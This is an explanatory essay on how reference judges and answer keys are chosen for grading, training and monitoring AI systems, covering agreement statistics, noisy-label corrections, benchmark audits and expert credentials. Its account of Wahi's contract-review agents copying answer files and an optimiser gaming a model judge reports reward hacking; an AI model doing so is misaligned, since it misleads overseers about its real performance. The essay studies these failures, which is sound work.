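# Choosing whose judgment counts as ground truth for AI oversight

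## What is a reference judge, and where does AI oversight depend on one?

A reference judge is a person, panel or system whose judgment people treat as correct when they train, test or monitor an AI system. Developers need one because a model's output doesn't show whether it is right. Judges make mistakes too, some far more than others, so developers have to choose among them.

A laboratory that wants to know how many of its language model's health answers are good must choose who grades them. It could ask family doctors or specialists, consultants or residents, one physician per answer or five. The choice can change the recorded grade, because a cardiologist may fail an answer about chest pain that a family doctor passes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one company's arrangement. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example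 responses, and researchers turn their feedback into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Instant above the human ones, a result that depends on the panel's judgment. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of this type tend to leave open whether the experts should be average or outstanding physicians, generalists or subspecialists, and whether a panel from another region or type of hospital would have graded differently.

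Ground truth is what is actually true, for instance whether the advice about chest pain was medically correct. A reference label is the answer or grade that a reference judge gives one item, used in place of the ground truth. Machine-learning researchers often use one term for both. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, defines "ground truth" in the field as the labels that people assume to be correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes the two, and notes that nobody would need annotators if the truth were available for every item. It also explains that a "gold" label usually comes from an expert, and a "silver" label from merging several annotators' answers, often by majority.

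In practice, people use these terms loosely. For example, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German on TikTok, uses the majority view of crowdworkers as its gold standard. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the items and agreed with the crowd on 88.3% of them. On the other 14, one of the two labels may be wrong, but the comparison alone can't show which.

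### Where reference labels enter

Preference data shape much of how a chat model behaves. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict many such picks, then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Each pick is a reference label that also influences training on responses no rater read, because the reward model scores those too.

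The answer key for a multiple-choice exam is a list of letters, but grading open-ended answers takes a rubric and someone to apply it. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, and also graded a large set of responses against them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of those grades, from 186 physicians. Most cases had only two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

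Physicians are slow and expensive, so researchers often let an AI model do the grading. They then need to check this model judge, usually against human labels. Buckley and colleagues compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks. The physicians agreed with one another on 67% to 95% of responses, depending on the task, and no off-the-shelf model reached that level on all five. On the most detailed rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' score 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. The error also varied between sets of cases. Claude marked one set much more harshly than the physicians did (an average of 71% against 88%) and another slightly more leniently.

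Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on at most a few dozen physician-graded cases per task. It matched or exceeded the physicians' own level of agreement on three of the five tasks, but it had learned to grade like one particular panel. They suggest that researchers could re-run old studies with another panel's preferences, for example by replacing generalists with specialists. So a handful of physicians can set the standard for thousands of later grades.

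*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, recommends keeping physicians as the reference and checking a model judge separately on every criterion. It cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians, in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The panels that check model judges can be very small. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a model judge graded the answers of 30 language models, and three physicians checked its grades on 108 responses. Two had between one and five years of clinical experience, and the third had more than twenty. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models checked the model judges.

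Monitoring also depends on labels. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and other bodies, describes "scanners". These programs, often language models themselves, search the records of an AI system's activity for behaviour such as refusals or cheating. A scanner's error rate is unknown until someone labels a sample by hand. The guide advises using one careful annotator for questions with objective answers and several for questions about something like harmfulness or tone.

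In its worked example, a scanner sorted runs of AI agents into four grades of refusal, and a researcher labelled the sample. The scanner matched the researcher's labels 99.0% of the time. After reviewing the results, the team widened its definition of indirect refusal to include agents that call a task unsolvable and give up. Under the new definition, some runs could get a different label even though their records were the same.

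### Who supplies the labels today

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged long machine-written texts. About 29% of the papers gave no background on the annotators. Of the rest, half used annotators described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. The median number of annotators was three. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote.

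A larger survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%, and they gave less detail when the labels were used to evaluate a model than when they went into a new dataset. Some authors may have trained their annotators without reporting it, but for most tasks a reader still can't tell from the paper how the annotators were prepared.

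"Expert" is also a broad category. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) recruited 160 physicians from 14 specialties to review its medical model's material; 47% were residents in their first or second year, 43% were more senior residents, and 10% were chief medical officers. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, sets a narrower rule: match annotators to the task's sub-specialty, send disputed items back to them, and treat only the reconciled labels as gold.

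Money often determines who the annotators are. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, all of whom had struggled to choose annotators, and seven said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. According to Munir and colleagues, requesters who hire crowdworkers tend to choose those who have been accurate in the past, work fast and seldom disagree with others. Munir and colleagues also describe a shift towards having people verify labels drafted by a model, and say these people are prone to confirm any draft that looks plausible.

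### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Selecting workers who seldom disagree does not ensure that they are right. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, judgments match ground truth, while agreement is how often judges give the same judgment, right or wrong. Researchers report agreement much more readily than accuracy because they need only a second judge to measure it.

Some agreement arises by luck, and researchers usually correct for that. Suppose two physicians, A and B, grade the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

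| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: unacceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. But each physician passes 80% of everything. If they handed out grades at random in those proportions, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges actually fill:

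κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how common each grade is. If each physician had passed only half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The coders in Mei and colleagues' own survey agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

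Now suppose the two physicians pass the same 80 answers and fail the same 20, so kappa is 1. Suppose also that 30 of the 80 recommend a dose that a recent trial has shown to be dangerous, and neither physician has read the trial. Both wrongly pass those 30 answers. Kappa is still 1, and would be even if they gave the same wrong verdict on all 100, because the formula compares the physicians' verdicts only with each other and not with the correct ones.

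The missed trial is a shared, systematic error. It biases every judge in the same direction, so it doesn't show up in the agreement figures. Random errors, such as a misread line or a lapse late in the day, affect different judges on different items. They show up as disagreement and, unlike shared errors, tend to cancel out as judges are added.

A judge can also be consistently strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that, in HealthBench, consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between the rubric criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. They interpret that remainder as noise in how particular physicians react to particular cases, but their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder must also include real differences in quality between answers.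 An error shared by all 186 physicians would not show up as a difference between them.

A judge who states probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated physician calls 50 answers "70% likely to be safe", about 35 should turn out safe. But a calibrated judge may still be unable to tell safe answers from dangerous ones. Where 80% of all answers are safe, a physician who writes "80%" on every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the dangerous ones. Scoring rules for probabilities take into account both calibration and the ability to tell the two apart.

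### Three kinds of question

Whether anyone can measure a judge's accuracy or calibration depends on the question.

For some questions, the answer later becomes known. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a diagnosis that a model named as likely. If a scanner reports that a software command failed, the report can be checked against the record. Forecasts of public events can also be checked against what happens. Judges of such questions build up a track record of scored results on earlier questions.

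Other questions have an answer that nobody can check before the developer has to use the label. One example is whether a patient whom the model told to wait would have done better in an emergency department, since the patient takes only one of the two courses. Another is whether a very long computer program contains a well-hidden flaw, since the flaw may surface years later or never.

Other questions depend on values, such as how bluntly a model should describe a poor prognosis, or how many needless emergency visits are worth one heart attack caught early. Two physicians who know the same relevant facts can still answer differently. HealthBench attributes part of its physicians' disagreement to differences in risk tolerance and communication style.

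A single medical answer can raise all three, and a split between judges does not show which one caused it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several sources of bad labels that need different fixes. An annotator may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may contain too little information, or the label may depend on personal values. The annotator may also belong to the wrong population, as when an AI model supplies what should have been human preferences. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question raised the odds of a split about two and a half times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguity account for about 3% of the variation, so clearer questions would remove some disagreement, but not much.

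### Four ways of choosing a judge

The most familiar way to choose a reference judge is by credentials and reputation. The laboratory looks for domain experts with the right training, position or experience, and finds them through degrees, job titles or the opinion of colleagues.

A laboratory can instead choose judges by their measured track record. Candidates answer questions whose answers later become known, or seed questions, whose answers the laboratory already has, and those with the best scores become the judges. A superforecaster, someone who ranked at the top for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, is a judge of this type.

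A laboratory that does not want to depend on one person can use a panel. Several judges grade each item, and a rule turns their grades into one label. The rule can be a majority vote, an average, or adjudication, in which the judges discuss their differences or another judge decides.

In market-style scoring, participants stake money or points on their judgments and gain or lose depending on the outcome. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Participants who have been right have more to stake, so they gain influence over later prices without anyone appointing them as judges.

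## What happens to a test or a trained model when the reference is wrong?

Judges picked by any of these four methods will still get some items wrong. In a test, a wrong label makes the model lose a point it earned or gain one it didn't. In training, the model can learn the judge's mistake from the label. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model and the judge make mistakes on the same items.

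### Scoring a model against an imperfect judge

Consider a test of yes-or-no items, in which a model reads medical answers and decides whether each one is safe. Let m be the share of items that the model gets right, and j the share that the judge gets right. The model earns a point whenever it matches the judge's label. Sometimes it matches because both are right. Sometimes both are wrong, and with only two possible answers they must then have given the same one. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, these two cases have probabilities mj and (1 − m)(1 − j), so the measured accuracy a is:

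a = mj + (1 − m)(1 − j)

If the judge is right 90% of the time, a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A model with a true accuracy of 0.99 scores 0.892. Even a perfect model scores only 0.90, because it loses a point on every item the judge got wrong.

Wrong labels also hide differences between models. The model with 0.99 accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model with 0.95 accuracy, but their measured error rates are 10.8% and 14%. On a test of a few hundred items, where chance can easily move a score by two points, a laboratory might conclude that the two models are nearly equal.

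When a question has more than two possible answers, a model and a judge who are both wrong often choose different wrong answers, so the second term shrinks. For open-ended questions, it nearly disappears, and the measured accuracy is close to mj.

A laboratory that knows j can work backwards from the score on yes-or-no items:

m = (a − (1 − j)) / (2j − 1)

A measured 0.86 with j = 0.90 gives 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95, which is right. But the correction needs a good judge and an accurate estimate of j. At j = 0.5 the judge is no better than a coin toss, the denominator is zero, and the score contains no information about the model. A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 leaves a denominator of 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in a by five. The laboratory also needs ground truth for some items to estimate j, and those may well be the easier ones, on which the judge does better than usual. If it estimates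 j at 0.92 when the real value is 0.90, it corrects the score of 0.86 to 0.93 instead of 0.95.

Shared errors do more harm than independent ones. Suppose that the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and that half of the model's mistakes fall on items that the judge also got wrong. They then match on 90% of items, and the correction turns 0.90 into 1.00, so a model that is wrong one time in ten looks perfect. One warning sign is a score above the judge's own accuracy, which a model with independent errors can reach only by luck. If a model scores 95% on a long test against a judge who is 90% accurate, the two share mistakes.

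### Models that copy the judge

In the extreme case, a model reproduces all of the judge's labels, including the wrong ones. Its true accuracy is 90%, the same as the judge's, but it scores 100%. The model with a true accuracy of 99% still scores 89.2%, so the worse model scores almost eleven points higher.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that copied from the answer key while reviewing commercial contracts. On one set of 47 cases, they found files containing the expected answers and scored 100% by copying them. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. A mistake in the key exposed the copying. For one case, the key listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, an answer that no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases in tests so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

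Models and judges can also share mistakes without copying. Both may have learned from the same outdated textbook, or the item may be hard for everyone. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 131 clinical studies of approved AI products that read eye images. In 29 of them, researchers compared the product with humans and had no other reference standard. Researchers in such a study can't tell which was right when the two disagree, and they won't notice a wrong reading that both give. A better reference can change a model's measured quality, as it did in a study of retinal images.

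### Rechecking only the disagreements

Relabelling a whole test is expensive, so researchers often recheck only the items where the model's answer differs from the label. This favours the model, because it can restore points the model lost to wrong labels but never removes points it gained by matching them.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no items, a model and a judge who are each right on 900 of them, and a recheck that always finds the truth:

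| | Independent errors | Half of the model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the model right | 90 | 50 |
| Only the judge right | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Score before the recheck | 82% | 90% |
| Score after the recheck | 91% | 95% |

If their errors are independent, the model and the judge disagree on 180 items. The recheck credits the model for the 90 it got right, which raises its score to 91%, one percentage point too high. If the model shares half of its errors with the judge, it keeps credit for 50 wrong answers and ends at 95%. In this second case, its score before the recheck was 90%, which happened to be correct, so the recheck made the measurement worse.

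The rechecked score equals the true accuracy plus the share of items that both got wrong. The corrected labels are also unfair to other models. When half of the errors are shared, 50 wrong labels remain, so a perfect model would score 95%, the same as the model whose true accuracy is 90%.

Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal the problem. In the example with shared errors, the model and the judge agree on 900 items, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who checked a random 180 of the 900 would find about ten mistakes and could estimate that there were about 50 in all.

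Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how much a check based on disagreement can miss. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), students helped collect the exam's questions from free online sources, and poor documentation of that process makes errors hard to trace. Some errors are copying mistakes, such as an answer key that lists C when the source's answer is B.

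EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong every time, so unanimous disagreement was a very good sign of a bad key. But an earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the comparison, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those questions. A laboratory that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, because at least one model picked the original keyed answer or the models split among the alternatives.

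*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical answer keys that included answers the models agreed with. It covered 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve got right. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It wasn't told which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key, and the auditor's objection counted only if that reviewer also rejected the key.

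Of the 125 flags that stood in the end, 60 were on questions that divided the leading models, at least 59 were on questions that every model missed, and at most six were on the 60 questions that every model got right. That last rate is much lower than the rate among questions they all missed, but it may be an underestimate, since an AI auditor can make the same mistakes as the models it checks. Many flagged keys were not plainly wrong. Of the 60 on questions that divided the leading models, 39 were ambiguous and 15 had an equally good alternative. Dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

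### What audits of answer keys have found

Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions and grading errors, as well as wrong keys, as faults in test items. In one example, a grader rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

Even when specialists write the questions, many of the answers can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents very hard questions contributed by specialists in many fields. Expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions using AI analysis and human review. It concluded that published research contradicted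 about 29% of the answers.

The exam's makers then checked a health-focused subset and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%. When they counted a question as bad if even one expert disagreed, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the apparent conflict between the two audits may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as bad.

The way the makers collected questions probably increased the share of wrong answer keys. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model "fails" a question with a wrong key by answering it correctly. As an invented example, suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that models answer 80% correctly. The filter keeps only 190 of the 950 sound questions. It keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because it rejects a bad question only if a model gives the same wrong answer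 as the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Any test that selects for difficulty in this way will collect wrong keys.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and the exam's makers later issued a refined version called HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and counts towards the model index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. If 18% of the reference answers to a set of open-ended questions are wrong, a perfect model can score only about 82%. Replacing those questions with sound ones raises that limit even if the model hasn't changed.

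In programming tests, the reference is usually software. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from an open-source project, then checks the model's code with tests taken from the project's own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, limited to 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one test called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so working code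 that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, even though three engineers had approved each one. The real share may be higher, because the second review left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably and so could easily have missed tests that let bad code through.

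Some models also had prior knowledge of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning and used them to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. Even a better programmer would have failed that problem if they had never seen the project. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems.

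OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers identified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The problem the engineers found most often was that a task's tests were too weak and let incomplete code pass. They found this in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Weak tests inflate scores, and researchers who look only at a model's failures will tend to miss them.

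### Wrong labels in training

Researchers can correct a test score once they find the bad labels, but by then the labels have already changed the behaviour of any model trained on them. The size of that change depends on whether the errors were random or systematic.

Suppose raters see many answers recommending a dangerous dose and, through lapses of attention, mark 10% of them acceptable. They also reject 10% of the safe answers. A reward model trained on these ratings learns that people accept about 10% of the dangerous answers and 90% of the safe ones, so it still scores the safe ones much higher. The gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 80, by the same factor of 2j − 1 as in the test scores. The developer can make up for this by collecting roughly 1/(2j − 1)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at j = 0.90 and about six times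 as many at j = 0.70. Random errors average out only if there are many similar items. If the model sees just one or two examples of a situation, one wrong rating can determine what it learns.

If all the raters have instead missed the trial that showed the danger, like the two physicians in the earlier example, they mark all of these answers acceptable, and the reward model learns to score them that way. More labels from the same raters only reinforce this error. If the raters preferred the dangerous dose to the alternatives, the chat model will learn to recommend it more often.

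In Wahi's example from contract review, a faulty program turned reviewers' comments into labels and recorded "no violation" whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The AI agent correctly pointed this out, but its answer counted as an error because the label was wrong. A second model, which rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score, deleted the rules on tax compliance. This improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

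The second model also found errors that nobody had given it. The model judge favoured certain keywords in the agent's explanations, so the optimiser rewrote the instructions to put those keywords into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding violations. These are one engineer's observations on sets of at most 100 cases, and the optimiser changed written instructions rather than the model itself. Still, reward-model training has the same weakness, because it also favours whatever scores higher, whether or not the score is deserved.

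Systematic error is also a problem for scalable oversight, the attempt to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who helped devise the method, has called systematic human error one of its weaknesses. A majority vote among several people would not remove an error that most of them share. The debaters also influence which point the human decides. So a judge who errs on only 1% of possible questions could err on most of those that come up, if a debater gains by steering the argument towards them.

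## Do credentials and reputation pick out accurate judges?

A laboratory looking for accurate judges usually starts with credentials and reputation, because it can check a degree or a job title in minutes, while measuring accuracy takes longer and requires questions with known answers. This works only if better-qualified and better-regarded people also judge more accurately. The evidence that they do is fairly good when experts are compared with outsiders, but much weaker when they are compared with one another.

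### The case for credentials

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. The layperson knows too little about the subject to decide who is right, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can still help: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' opinions of the two people, signs of bias, and track records.

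Laypeople find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because most of the premises are technical. They may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a practised debater can create the same impression. Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

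Credentials are a form of other experts' opinion. A university that awards a degree has judged that the student has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. Goldman's reason for trusting that judgment is the experts' track record. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Astronomers whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people don't, and it is reasonable to expect their students to know it too. So a degree in astronomy is good evidence of expertise because someone has checked astronomers' predictions.

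Teachers can pass on their mistakes as well. Suppose that an expert, X, endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which takes a claim from even odds to a probability of 80%. If a second expert, Y, also endorses it, the odds are multiplied again by

P(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is true) / P(Y endorses it | X endorses it and it is false)

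If Y is as good as X and reached the conclusion independently, this ratio is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If Y believes whatever X teaches, the ratio is 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence. Fifty graduates who all took a point from the same teacher provide no more evidence for it than the teacher alone. Goldman adds that an outsider will struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole field, since the other experts they might consult have it too.

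*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when experience should produce good judgment. Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

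Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock-picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can mislead too. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm each hunch but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

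Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Professionals may not notice where their skill ends. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each one, even though statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

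Physicians get some feedback when they treat patients, though it is often late or incomplete. They usually get none when they grade a chatbot's answers, because no patient outcome shows whether the grade was right. Years of clinical practice may therefore teach a physician to treat chest pain but not to spot a subtle mistake in a paragraph about it.

### Six workshops with professionals

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether well-regarded experts give better answers. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, where 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology answered questions. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

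After brief introductions, each participant privately rated how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would do on test questions about the workshop's topic, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating a person received from the other participants was a measure of their status.

Each group then answered five to ten factual questions, whose answers the researchers had taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw the whole group's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's error as the average distance between their best guesses and the truth, after rescaling each question to the range of the group's answers so that no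 single question dominated.

The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94. Ratings also rose with years of experience in all six groups. Their correlation with publications was statistically significant in only two groups, as was their correlation with qualifications.

The last two columns of the table give the correlation between a person's rating and their error. A negative number means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth.

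| Workshop topic | People | Questions | Rating and years of experience | Rating and error, first answers | Rating and error, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
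| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations with error was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that status can't identify the accurate people in a group, and that the only way to find them is to test them.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.30, a study of that size would fail to detect it about three times out of four. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, including five of the six for the second answers, although one of those five is practically zero. Combining the six correlations for the second answers, with more weight for larger groups, gives about −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.01. The first answers give almost the same figure, −0.19. The pooled data are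 compatible with no relationship, but a modest advantage for well-regarded people fits them better.

The short tests probably also made any real relationship look weaker, because luck has a large influence on a person's score when there are only five to ten questions. A test's reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two such tests, and the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of that reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a figure assumed for illustration, a true correlation of −0.30 would show up as about −0.19.

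Even a true correlation of −0.30 would help little in choosing a judge. If ratings and errors both follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen participants would be the more accurate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The organisers had also invited everyone for their relevant training or experience, so the workshops compared professionals with one another and cannot show whether professionals do better than laypeople. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts generally estimated facts in their own field better than laypeople did.

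Burgman later took part in a forecasting project with the US intelligence service, in which five research groups worked independently. In the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, he says all five found that experience, publications, memberships and status did not predict a person's accuracy. The only useful predictor was earlier performance on similar questions.

### Political experts and fame

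The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts for much longer and on much harder questions. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them for predictions both inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

Kahneman and Klein report that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political forecasts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that accuracy did not depend on the usual credentials, such as years of experience or working in one's own field, but did depend on thinking style. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information "foxes". The foxes were better calibrated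 and better at telling events that would happen from events that would not.

CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that more famous experts were less accurate, and that more confident experts were less reliable. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's review of the book, which describes the same pattern. A summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory reports a narrower finding, that media prominence correlated with overconfidence. The two versions are not equivalent, because an overconfident forecaster can still know which events are more likely than others while giving probabilities that are too extreme.

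In an article for Project Syndicate, Tetlock contrasts two views of how pundits become famous. On the optimistic view, newspapers and broadcasters compete for the best experts, so anyone with a poor record soon disappears. Sceptics reply that the media choose whoever appeals to the audience's prejudices. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock advises experts who want media attention not to be diffident. If producers prefer confident guests and confident people make worse forecasts, fame will correlate with lower accuracy even if nobody wants bad forecasts.

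This finding is about fame in the media. A laboratory that asks cardiologists to name a good cardiologist relies on a different kind of reputation, that among colleagues who have seen the person work. In Burgman's workshops, though, even colleagues' ratings were only weakly related to accuracy.

Tetlock's subject was also unusually unfavourable to experts. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. If nobody can do a task well, qualifications can't predict who will. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock calls political experts very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, and says their weakness is forecasting. A laboratory might therefore use them to decide what a test should cover, without treating their predictions as the correct answers.

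### Physicians' years in practice

Medicine has more regular patterns than world politics and gives faster feedback, so experience ought to help more. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 59 articles that related a physician's age or years in practice to knowledge or quality of care. Some articles reported on more than one group of outcomes, which made 62 evaluations in all:

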